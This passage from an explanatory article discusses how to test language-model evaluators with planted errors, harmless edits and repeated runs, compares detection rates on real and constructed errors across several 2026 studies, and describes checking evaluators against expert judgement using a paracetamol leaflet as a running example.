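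Other labels may still be wrong even after someone confirms that the planted error exists. Selvam and Ghosh recorded whether each answer had adopted the planted claim, while their evaluators looked for any factual error. People reviewed 25 cases in which an evaluator had flagged an answer labeled as avoiding the claim, and found no genuine false alarms. The answer contained a different error, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear.

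*Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, uses an evaluator that grades short explanations of why viewers like or dislike a livestreamer. It grades them on six qualities, such as relevance, specificity and grounding in the stream. To create candidate negative examples, the researchers matched explanations with the wrong context, reversed likes and dislikes, substituted generic descriptions, and added unsupported details. Experts confirmed that each intended change was present and then labelled every quality it had affected, without knowing where the explanation came from.

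Scoring an edited explanation on every quality takes more work than recording only the intended error, but a single edit can affect several qualities. An invented detail makes an explanation less well grounded and may also make it more specific. If the developer lowered only the grounding score, an evaluator that correctly gave a higher specificity score would seem to be wrong. The researchers trained their evaluators on these labels and on labels for ordinary explanations. On a four-point overall score, the best trained evaluator differed from the experts by an average of 0.20 points, compared with 0.58 for an untrained model and 0.12 between experts.

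They also divided the material by streamer and livestream before editing it, so that related explanations couldn't appear in both the training and test sets. Likewise, if a developer uses the leaflet with the changed dose to improve the evaluator's prompt, the other two copies of that leaflet shouldn't be in the final test.

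## How is an evaluator's sensitivity to errors tested?

A developer can run the evaluator on matched pairs of sound and damaged outputs and see whether the verdict changes within each pair. But verdicts also change without an error, because some evaluators give different verdicts on the same output from one run to the next, and some react to harmless edits. A good test therefore runs the evaluator in three ways on the same outputs. The runs for the paracetamol leaflet would look like this.

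| What the evaluator receives | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The original, several times | The accepted leaflet | The same verdict every time |
| A harmless edit | The same advice as a bulleted list | No change |
| A damaging edit | "no more than 12 tablets in 24 hours" | A change from accept to reject |

The repeated runs measure how much the evaluator's output varies on the same input. The harmless edit tests invariance, and the damaging edit tests sensitivity. Dev and colleagues' Judge Reliability Harness combines both kinds of edit.

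If the originals are all acceptable, the sensitivity test also gives Youden's *J*. This is the share of original–damaged pairs in which the evaluator rejects only the damaged copy, minus the share in which it rejects only the original. The difference equals *d* − *f* because pairs with the same verdict on both versions cancel out. Damaged copies of the same leaflet are not independent, so the confidence interval has to take account of the number of originals.

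### Verdicts that change on their own

Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero reduces the variation in its verdicts but does not eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of reversed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Ayyagari (2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable*) ran four evaluators ten times each at temperature 0 on one cloud platform. On the same benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed 4.9%. All of its reversals occurred on roughly one in eight comparisons, where it reversed about 40% of its verdicts. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

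If an evaluator reverses 8% of its verdicts when rerun on unchanged inputs and 12% after damaging edits, most of the reversals after the edits are probably noise. Taking the majority verdict of several runs, for both the originals and the damaged copies, reduces the noise but doesn't correct consistent mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate.

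### Why a test needs both kinds of edit

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator with a pair of numbers, (*S*, *R*). *S* is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and *R* is the share of meaningful edits that change it. A perfect evaluator scores 1 on both. Evaluator A, which accepts everything, has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, so it passes every invariance test. An evaluator that reversed its verdict after any edit would have *S* = 0 and *R* = 1, so it would pass every sensitivity test. Both evaluators are useless, but their scores average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues never report *R* without *S*. They also prove that neither number limits the other, so evidence that an evaluator ignores length or layout doesn't show whether it notices errors.

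*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen2.5 model on pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. The model wrongly preferred one answer 25.8% of the time. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero but also made the model less sensitive to real differences. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, the model chose it only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and declared a tie in the remaining cases.

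In the 2024 study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, Llama 3 70B was instead too strict. When given a correct answer for comparison, it gave a perfect score to no more than 5% of the damaged answers in any group, but it also gave one to only 13% of the answers with harmless edits.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the rubric. Rewriting the leaflet in formal language shouldn't change its score for medical accuracy, but it should lower its score on a rubric that requires plain English.

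### Lower scores and changed verdicts

Suppose an evaluator scores leaflets from 0 to 5, and the developer counts 3 or more as a pass. If the overdose lowers a leaflet's score from 5 to 4, the evaluator has reacted to the error, but the leaflet still passes, so it doesn't count toward the detection rate. A leaflet that drops from 3 to 2 does count because it now fails, even though its score fell by the same amount.

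Studies that count any lower score as a detection can report higher detection rates than a pass-or-fail check would, because a score can fall without changing the verdict. Reporting both the average drop in score and the share of verdicts that changed is best, because the remedy depends on both. Changing the threshold won't help if scores don't fall. If they fall but verdicts stay the same, a higher threshold may help, though it would also cause more false alarms.

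### Undetected errors by category

Doddapaneni and colleagues ran both tests before Chen and colleagues, who present the combination as new for evaluators. Doddapaneni and colleagues' set has 1,884 damaging edits in 22 categories and 516 harmless ones. GPT-4 Turbo, the main evaluator, scored each original and each edited answer. The table shows how often a damaging edit failed to lower the score when the prompt asked for a score and an explanation.

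| Ability | Share of errors that did not lower the score |
|---|---|
| Long-form writing | incoherence 10%, grammar 57%, inconsistency 58%, vagueness 67%, wrong order of events 75%, spelling 80% |
| Factual accuracy | reversed fact 46%, similar but wrong fact 51%, wrong name 51%, added false fact 56%, wrong number 59%, missing fact 64% |
| Following instructions | doing too much 38%, doing too little 43%, ignoring the format 58%, wrong sequence 59%, false assumptions 85% |
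| Reasoning | miscopied number 14%, wrong unit 21%, wrong formula 22%, miscalculation 23%, wrong final answer 44% |

GPT-4 Turbo was best at catching reasoning errors, but even in that category it missed 44% of the final answers that contradicted a correct solution just above them. Sometimes an evaluator's explanation mentioned an error that its score didn't reflect, but this accounted for only a small part of the misses.

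With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lowered the score for about 51% of the damaging edits, but it also changed the score for 29% of the harmless ones. Adding a rubric to the prompt reduced these figures to about 33% and 4%. GPT-4 Turbo caught more errors with the simpler prompts, and Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that it performed better with them, but the gap between the two rates was wider with the rubric, at 29 points instead of 22.

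Reviewers kept an edit if it deserved a lower score, and a spelling mistake can lower the score without making an answer unacceptable, so these figures don't measure how often bad outputs are accepted. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the original answers and the first drafts of the edits, and it is now several generations old.

### Results by type and severity

An evaluator can do well overall and still be poor at detecting one type of error. Li and colleagues asked seven evaluators to choose between a sound answer and a flawed one. On 139 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, choosing the sound answer 76% of the time. It was right 81% of the time when the flaw was an invented fact, but only 37% of the time when the flawed answer left out an important qualification.

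Li and colleagues call Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini the most sensitive to omitted qualifications. The two models chose correctly in 57% and 52% of these pairs, the highest scores, although they were among the weakest evaluators overall. But guessing between two answers gives 50%, and GPT-4o-mini got only 51% right overall, so it may have been guessing. Claude's 37% would mean that it tended to prefer the answer without the qualification, but there were only 30 pairs of this type, and the 95% interval, from 23% to 52%, includes 50%. Reducing the margin of error to ten percentage points either way would take about 100 edits of each type.

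Severity ratings should come from experts, because a model may rank errors differently. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and language models rated several kinds of error. People's ratings for colour errors and age errors were about 20 points apart, while GPT-4o's were only 2 points apart.

A developer can also make the same error more or less severe. Usami and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed by one to five requirements. The weakest of their three evaluators chose the better answer 61% of the time when the difference was one requirement, and all three always chose it when the difference was five. For the leaflet, raising the daily limit from 8 tablets to 9, 12 and then 24 would show how large an overdose must be before the evaluator rejects it.

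### Overstated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues measured *S* and *R* for one kind of error, scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. A claim can overreach in scope, by covering more cases than the evidence supports, or in strength, by sounding too certain. For example, if a claim says a method "may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens its scope, and changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" raises its strength.

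One model edited the sentences, a model from a different family checked the edits, and three annotators read all 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was the original. The researchers kept a type of edit only if the annotators agreed on it at least 75% of the time. The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to overstate a claim.

Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless were kept, mainly because the annotators disagreed about two types that lengthened the sentence. Some of the added phrases, such as "as is well known", made a new claim. One annotator also thought that describing something more precisely changed what the sentence claimed. Developers need to check harmless edits as carefully as damaging ones.

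An evaluator that changes its verdict easily will have a high *R* and a low *S*, so comparing evaluators on *R* alone would be unfair. Chen and colleagues asked each evaluator for a graded score and applied their own cut-off to turn it into a verdict. Moving the cut-off produces a series of (*S*, *R*) pairs for each evaluator. They compared the evaluators at cut-offs where *S* was at least 0.90, which they call matched invariance.

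| Evaluator | *S* | *R* | *R*, wider scope | *R*, greater strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
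| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the evaluators changed their verdict after 31.9% of the overstatements and 5.5% of the harmless edits. They responded to the errors, since an overstatement was about six times as likely as a harmless edit to change the verdict, but they still missed about two overstatements in three.

All seven evaluators changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim's scope than when it made the claim stronger, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. Edits such as turning "some" into "all" altered 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge such as "may" altered 21.0%. The two groups overlap, however, because deleting the conditions under which a result holds counts as a change in strength, yet it altered verdicts more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit.

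The comparison has some weaknesses. The matching is loose, with *S* ranging from 0.906 to 0.979. GLM-4.7 Flash's scores allowed only two usable cut-offs, which may partly explain its low *R*. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest *R*, but it gave the same score only 41% of the time when it rescored an item. Most of the evaluators are small or inexpensive models, and an overstated claim is a subtle error, so 0.319 is a poor guide to how often a leading model would notice a wrong dose. The paper's abstract describes how the two kinds of overstatement respond to prompts that demand accuracy, but Chen and colleagues never ran that experiment.

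### What surface features can predict

Evaluators with a low *R* can still agree well with a public benchmark if its labels are partly predictable from style. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features of the answers in five public sets, such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. Four of the sets contain pairs of answers with a label for the better one. The predictors matched 55% to 67% of those labels, when guessing would match 50%. (The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure.)

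The human votes in MT-Bench were the most predictable labels, at 67.4%. RewardBench was designed to prevent evaluators from succeeding by favouring long answers, but choosing the shorter answer is correct for 59.7% of its pairs. The labels in RM-Bench, which varies the style of both answers, were the least predictable, at 54.7%.

Agreeing with 67% of the MT-Bench votes therefore doesn't show that an evaluator understands the answers. The predictors' results don't prove that evaluators rely on surface features, because the predictors learned from each set's own labels, which evaluators don't normally do.

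### High accuracy with low detection

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests evaluators with repeated runs, harmless edits and damaging edits. One model writes most of the edits and another checks them. The tool can also edit the evaluator's prompt and rubric. In one audit, reordering the rubric's criteria changed 15.9% of the scores by more than the permitted margin, compared with 4.0% on repeated runs.

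On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the evaluators had to decide whether a solution was correct. The researchers repeated the audit with edits from two models.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on originals | Verdicts changed by harmless edits | Damaging edits detected (Qwen 3.8 Max) | Damaging edits detected (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0–96.8% | 0.7% | 41.1% | 54.9% |
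| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0–98.4% | 0.3–0.6% | 48.6% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.4–90.8% | 3.6–3.9% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the original solutions almost perfectly and hardly reacted to harmless edits, but they missed between a third and three-fifths of the damaging edits. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, detected only 10.0% of Qwen's damaging edits and 9.2% of Kimi's, although it was over 90% accurate on the originals.

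No person checked the edits, so some of the apparent misses may be solutions that were still correct. The tool's catalogue includes damage such as a broken output format, which can leave a mathematical solution correct. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash to be a perfect evaluator, about half of Qwen's edits and a third of Kimi's would have to be harmless. In a different task, Farrow and colleagues' reviewers saw no effect on a patient's care in about a fifth of reviews, which is well below both shares.

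Across GSM8K and MT-Bench, changing the model that wrote the edits moved the detection rate by 7.5 points on average. Li and colleagues found a larger effect, with errors written by Claude up to 40 points harder to detect than errors written by GPT-4o with the same subtlety rating. The ranking of the evaluators still stayed much the same for most types of error. Because a detection rate depends on the edits used, developers should compare evaluators on the same set.

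On MT-Bench, the evaluators detected 47% to 69% of the damaging edits, but the scoring rule makes these results harder to interpret. The audit that Hassell and colleagues describe in detail used a scale from 1 to 10. It allowed a one-point change after a harmless edit, but counted any decrease after a damaging edit as a detection. A drop from 8 to 7 would therefore pass both tests, so some of the detections may be ordinary variation in the scores.

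### Reversing the rubric

Another sensitivity test changes the rubric instead of the output. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. For 1,000 conversations, they had a model rewrite a criterion to mean the opposite, and checked the rewritten criteria by hand. The evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each answer against both versions. It reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama.

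Many of the unchanged verdicts could be right, even though they make it look as if the evaluator mostly ignored the criterion. For the Gemma answers, the evaluator said in 824 of the 832 unchanged verdicts that the answer violated both versions of the criterion. If one version requires an answer to recommend a blood test and the reversed version requires it to advise against one, an answer that doesn't mention blood tests violates both. A fairer test would use only answers that people had confirmed to satisfy exactly one version.

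Bagaria and colleagues also found that classifiers could predict the evaluator's verdicts from the criterion alone, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. This could happen even if the evaluator bases each verdict on the answer, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others.

The test of reversed answers is more informative about error detection. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The evaluator judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of the pairs and got both wrong in 17.8%. Based on the full counts, it rejected about 60% of the violating answers and 41% of the satisfying ones, so *J* was only 0.20. The only evaluator in the study was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some of the wrong verdicts may be random variation.

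## Do results on constructed errors hold for real ones?

An evaluator that detects most constructed errors may not detect most real ones. An editor adds the error to a sound text, so it is often the only thing wrong with the output, and it may clash with the sentences around it. That can make it easier to notice than the system's own mistakes. But constructed errors can also be harder to notice, because a single wrong page number in an otherwise perfect legal brief is difficult to spot, while a real failure may involve several errors at once. So a developer can't tell in advance whether the detection rate on constructed errors is higher or lower than the rate on real ones.

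Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify test sets by where their errors come from. Natural sets contain errors that models made while doing the intended task. Semi-natural sets contain errors that researchers provoked, for example by withholding information the model needed. Synthetic sets contain errors that someone inserted. Inserting errors makes it easy to cover every type, but Belikova and Rykov warn that performance on synthetic sets may not carry over to natural failures. *HalOmi* (2023) gives the same warning about machine translation, after comparing ordinary translations with ones from a deliberately disturbed model.

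### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test tried on clearly ill and clearly healthy people looks better than it would in a clinic, because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease and healthy volunteers seldom have the other conditions that cause false alarms. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies that sample people with and without the disease separately tend to select an unrealistic range of cases.

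Epidemiologists have estimated the effect using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one:

odds ratio = (*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)) ÷ (*f* ÷ (1 − *f*))

In a 1999 analysis of 218 test evaluations, the odds ratio was 3.0 times as high when researchers recruited patients and controls separately as when they used an ordinary clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). In a 2006 analysis of 487 studies, the factor was 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had that design, so the interval was very wide, from 0.6 to 37. The exaggeration was large for a laboratory test for infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

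For evaluator B in the running example, the odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.056 = 27. If this ratio were three times as high and a higher detection rate accounted for the whole increase, B would appear to catch 82% of bad outputs instead of 60%.

Developers can't correct their own results by a factor of three, because the effect varies so much from test to test. The analogy is also imperfect, because a severe case is still a natural case of the disease, whereas a constructed error comes from an editor and may be unlike anything the system would write. An editor can also make errors subtler than the real ones, which would bias the detection rate downwards. The healthy volunteers are less of a concern, since a developer with nearly all-positive labels has plenty of ordinary acceptable outputs on which to measure the false alarm rate, so most of the uncertainty is about *d*.

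### Real and constructed errors compared

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap, for image captions. Annotators corrected the mistakes in long captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for 1,000 images, and another model then inserted new errors into the corrected captions. The researchers asked a range of models to mark the exact words that were wrong. The table shows the share of wrong words that Gemini 3 Pro marked.

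| Type of error | Real errors | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misread text | 40% | 88% |
| Material | 17% | 66% |
| Number | 12% | 55% |
| Colour | 10% | 72% |
| Spatial relation | 9% | 63% |

The gap in detection between real and inserted errors appears within every error type, so a different mix of types can't explain it. GPT-5.4, which didn't write the captions, marked 9% of the wrong words in the real set and 61% in the inserted set, so the gap isn't only a matter of Gemini 3 Pro missing its own mistakes, though it may do that too. Marking exact words is harder than rejecting a caption, so the share of wrong words each model missed may overstate how many bad captions it would accept.

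Wang and colleagues had already tried to make the inserted errors harder to detect. A second model, GPT-5.2, read each caption without the image, and the researchers removed any error it could identify from the text alone. After two rounds of filtering, GPT-5.2 found 53% of the wrong words when given the image, down from 75%. A third round made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 scored 8% on real errors, so filtering closed only about a third of the gap between inserted and real errors.

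Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a similar difference in peer review. They inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers on AI, and their review system caught over 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of an error, it identified the stated reason in 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar criticism counted. Some of this gap has other causes, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, the system was built for machine learning papers, and some of the stated reasons were vague. But the inserted contradictions also had flaws that could make them easier to detect. In an audit of 50, human raters found that 34% didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

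Real errors can be harder to detect than constructed ones of the same form. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 147 errors from published corrections, all of which could be fixed by replacing words, like the study's synthetic errors. The model did far worse on the real errors, with an F1 score of 10.6% for identifying the faulty sentences. The researchers suggest that catching them often takes background knowledge that the text doesn't supply.

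False citations show the opposite pattern. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can tell real references from false ones. GPT-5.1 caught 89% of 46 false citations from documented incidents, 85% of 410 that the researchers made by editing real references, and only 66% of 90 that a language model invented on request. It caught all 60 citations that the researchers labelled "adversarial", so errors that people expect to be difficult may not be difficult for the evaluator.

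The difference between the real and the edited citations could be chance, but real ones might well be easier to catch because 79% of them had more than one faulty field, compared with only 13% of the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 88% of citations with one faulty field and 95% of those with several.

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) reports that real and constructed errors were equally difficult. Five models looked for conflicts in retrieved business information, and their accuracy differed by about four percentage points between 27 natural conflicts and 282 synthetic ones. The paper calls the two equivalent because the confidence interval for the difference lay within 20 points either way. That margin is generous, since a 15-point gap would matter a lot to most developers.

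### Eleven ways to damage a class diagram

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben et al., 2026) tests whether constructed errors can at least identify the better evaluator. Its evaluators check class diagrams, which software engineers use to show the main concepts in a system, their attributes and the relationships between them. A diagram for a library might have classes for books and members, linked by loans. Each evaluator compares a diagram with a written description of the system and lists anything in the diagram that doesn't fit.

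The researchers started from 50 pairs of diagrams and descriptions, 45 from a collection curated by experts and five simpler ones of their own. They wrote 11 edit rules and applied each rule once to every diagram it suited, which produced 547 damaged diagrams. A program carried out five of the rules by itself, while the other six needed a language model to invent a believable addition.

The study tested six configurations, using three models, each with a short and a more detailed prompt. A program compared each issue an evaluator reported with a one-line description of the planted defect, and counted a detection if any issue was similar enough. On a hand-labelled sample, 86% of the detections the program counted were correct, and it counted 95% of the true detections.

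Overall, the evaluators detected 82.4% of the defects, but the rate depended heavily on the edit.

| Edit | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Remove something | attribute 62.3%, class 72.6%, relationship 72.8% |
| Reverse a relationship | 76.3% |
| Add something plausible but unjustified | class 76.5%, attribute 77.2% |
| Add an irrelevant relationship | 77.5% |
| Add a technical detail | class 86.6%, attribute 92.6% |
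| Add something from an unrelated subject | class 95.8%, attribute 97.8% |

A developer could therefore raise the overall figure just by including more easy edits. The researchers inspected 79 difficult cases and confirmed that 69 of the edits had made the diagram worse, and that the other ten had done little harm.

For comparison, the same six configurations assessed ten undamaged diagrams and reported 428 issues. Four annotators with relevant expertise judged whether the issues were valid, with two annotators per issue. The two agreed on only 65% of the issues. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32. Another annotator settled the disagreements and the uncertain cases.

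| | Planted defects detected | Reported issues that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (e4b) | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| Short prompt | 77.7% | 26.9% |
| Detailed prompt | 87.0% | 48.6% |

Both methods ranked the three models in the same order and ranked the detailed prompt higher. They ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of configurations the same way, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.62. Delcourt and colleagues conclude that constructed defects give a useful signal for comparing evaluators, but the evidence from six configurations is weak. Two unrelated rankings of six items would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.95.

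The two methods also measure different things: the edits measure detection, or how many known defects the evaluator finds, while the expert review measures precision, or how many of its complaints are justified. GPT-5-mini detected almost as many planted defects as GPT-5.3-Codex, but nearly two-thirds of its complaints about undamaged diagrams were wrong. An evaluator that reports many issues will often mention the planted defect by luck, and the configurations reported about seven issues per diagram on average, so some detections may be accidental. To find out how many, one could check how often the issues reported for an undamaged diagram match the description of a defect it doesn't have.

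The study provides evidence about rankings, but it can't show whether the evaluators' detection rate for real defects is close to 82.4%, because nobody listed all the real defects in the ten undamaged diagrams.

### A correct ranking with the wrong rates

On the image captions, the models found several times as many inserted errors as real ones, but their rankings on the two sets were very similar, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.95. A developer could have relied on the inserted errors to choose between those models, but not to estimate their detection rate on real errors, which would have come out far too high. An inflated *d* also distorts any pass rate that the developer corrects with it.

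Rankings can change too. In *HALLMARK*'s main development set, which consists mostly of constructed errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of false citations and a lookup tool called bibtex-updater caught 82%. On 169 false citations from literature reviews that ChatGPT had written, the tool caught 93% and Claude 87%. Most of these citations, 139 of the 169, were to papers that don't exist, and the tool caught every one because it couldn't find them in any database. It caught only a quarter of the citations that gave a real paper the wrong authors. The main set spreads its errors more evenly across types, so it gave more weight to the tool's weaknesses. (The two sets also cover different academic fields.)

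### Checks that reduce the risk

The most direct check is to compare the evaluator's detection rate on constructed errors with its rate on the available real failures. Suppose evaluator B catches 54 of 60 constructed errors (90%) but only 6 of 10 real failures. If its true detection rate were the same for both, a shortfall this large would occur only about 3% of the time, so the constructed errors are probably too easy. If B had caught 8 of the 10, the result would be consistent with any true rate from 44% to 97%, including 90%, so ten real failures can reveal a large gap but can't rule one out.

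Developers should also match the types and severity of the errors to incident records. Of 72 false citations that *HALLMARK* took from published investigations, 40 were wholly invented papers, and seven of the benchmark's 14 error types didn't occur at all. A developer can still test every type equally and then weight the results. For the paracetamol leaflet, suppose an evaluator catches 90% of wrong doses, 40% of omitted warnings and 60% of overstated benefits. The plain average is 63%. If the incident log contains 10% wrong doses, 70% omitted warnings and 20% overstated benefits, the weighted rate is

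0.1 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 49%

Weighting corrects for the mix of error types, but it doesn't help if the constructed errors within each type are too obvious, as they were in the image captions. It also depends on incident records, which are often incomplete.

Using several editors and model families shows how much the result depends on the source of the errors. Hassell and colleagues' detection rates varied with the editing model, and the gap between *HALLMARK*'s edited and model-written citations was 19 points for GPT-5.1. The developer should report the range across editors. A narrow range is reassuring, but all the editors' errors could still be cleaner than the system's.

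Experts can try to tell constructed failures from real ones without knowing their source. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written programs (83.7%) for students' work. This rate is hard to interpret alone, because it would be 100% if annotators attributed every program to a student. The developer also needs to know how often annotators correctly identify students' programs.

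Constructed errors may differ from real ones as a group even if experts can't tell them apart individually. In the same study, mistakes in conditions and boundary values made up 68% of the model-written errors. Students' errors were more varied, and 28% of them didn't fit any of the named categories. The annotators rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 on average, compared with 3.78) because each of the model's errors looked like a single textbook misconception.

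Finally, the developer can train a simple classifier on length and format alone and see whether it can separate the constructed negative examples from the acceptable outputs. If it can, an evaluator might also separate them without detecting any errors. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that in HaluEval, a test set for which researchers asked ChatGPT to write false answers, those answers averaged 66 characters and the ordinary answers 14. A program that only counted characters would do well on it. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that false answers in a set of questions about financial filings averaged 76.5 words, compared with 35.0 for correct ones.

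*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that models' natural false answers also tend to be longer, so a difference in length isn't always an artefact. The developer should also test whether the classifier can tell real failures from constructed ones. If it can do so easily, the constructed errors have a style of their own.

*HALLMARK* includes a check of this kind. A classifier using eight features, such as title length and number of authors, labelled 58.8% of citations correctly. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 54.2%. This small advantage is close to the lowest that Chen and colleagues' predictors achieved on public benchmarks. The researchers also compared real and constructed citations on three surface features and found no significant difference for six of nine error types. They had only about 5 to 20 real citations per type, so they rightly did not claim that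 the two were equivalent.

The classifier's score is also a baseline for the evaluator. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies this reasoning to methods that look for false answers in a model's internal activity. If such a method does no better than a comparison of the text alone, its success may come entirely from how the test set was made. If the classifier does well on matched pairs, the developer can have the same editor make a harmless change to each original, so that acceptable and damaged outputs carry the same traces of editing.

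## How should the evaluator be checked against expert judgement?

Experts label the real outputs and confirm that the constructed errors are errors. When they accept nearly all the real outputs, their ratings alone can't show whether the outputs are good, the experts are lenient, or the experts overlooked mistakes.

### Two clinicians and the same 200 cases

In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, one of the four clinicians found errors in about 9% of the medical specialties that a language model had chosen, while the others found hardly any. A colleague who rated the same 200 cases as the strict clinician found no errors, so the difference was not due to a harder batch. A developer who relied only on that colleague's ratings would have had no negative examples for checking an evaluator.

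The scale probably encouraged leniency. "Incorrect" meant that the choice had no logical connection to the diagnosis. Choices that were relevant but less than ideal fell into two middle categories, which the researchers counted as acceptable. The clinicians also rated the model's choice instead of naming a specialty themselves.

With only two raters and no known errors in the batch, we can't tell whether the strict clinician was too fussy or the other was careless.

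### A blind check with planted errors

Planting known errors can show whether the experts catch them. Suppose two pharmacists will rate 200 leaflets written by a model. The developer adds 30 more leaflets, each with one confirmed error, such as a dose that is too high, and shuffles them in. The 30 should be altered copies of leaflets outside the 200, since a pharmacist who saw both the original and the altered copy would notice the difference. Airport security services test screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

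Each pharmacist rates all 230 leaflets alone, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts or the other pharmacist's ratings. The developer can tell them that the batch contains test items, but not how many or which ones. If half the batch were planted, the pharmacists would soon expect errors and read more carefully than usual. Planting only 30 leaflets avoids most of that effect, but gives only a rough estimate of each pharmacist's detection rate. A pharmacist who catches 24 of the 30 has a detection rate of 80%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%.

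A third expert then settles disagreements between the pharmacists, and between the pharmacists and the evaluator. This expert should see the arguments but not who made them, because they might otherwise favor a colleague over the evaluator.

Settling disagreements can't uncover a bad leaflet that everyone accepted. The developer therefore also has a new expert rate a random sample of the unanimously accepted leaflets, preferably with more time and with reference books at hand. Without this step, the final labels have a form of verification bias.

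Two independent raters also make it possible to estimate roughly how many bad leaflets they miss. Suppose each pharmacist correctly rejects 10 of the 200 ordinary leaflets, and 4 of the rejected leaflets are the same. The second pharmacist then caught 4 of the 10 bad leaflets that the first found, which suggests a detection rate of about 40%. If the second pharmacist's 10 rejections are 40% of all the bad leaflets, there are 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 in total, of which the pharmacists found 16 and both missed 9. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the pharmacists miss bad leaflets independently of each other. Subtle errors are hard for everyone to spot, so the true number is probably higher than 25.

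### What follows if the experts miss errors too

In the running example, experts rejected 10 of 200 outputs. Suppose planted errors show that these experts catch only about half of all bad outputs. The set then probably contains about 20 bad outputs, including about ten that the experts labelled "acceptable". Evaluator B rejected 6 of the 10 known bad outputs and 10 of the other 190, so its true error rates depend on how many of the bad outputs that the experts missed are among those last 10 rejections.

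| Hidden bad outputs that B rejected | True *d* | True *f* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% | 10 ÷ 180 = 5.6% |
| Six | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 4 ÷ 180 = 2.2% |
| All ten | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 0 ÷ 180 = 0% |

B's measured detection rate is 60%, but its true rate could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 80%, even before allowing for the small sample. If B tends to overlook the same errors as the experts, the true rate is near the bottom of that range. Experts can narrow the range by rechecking B's ten apparent false alarms and a sample of the 180 outputs that B and the experts both accepted.

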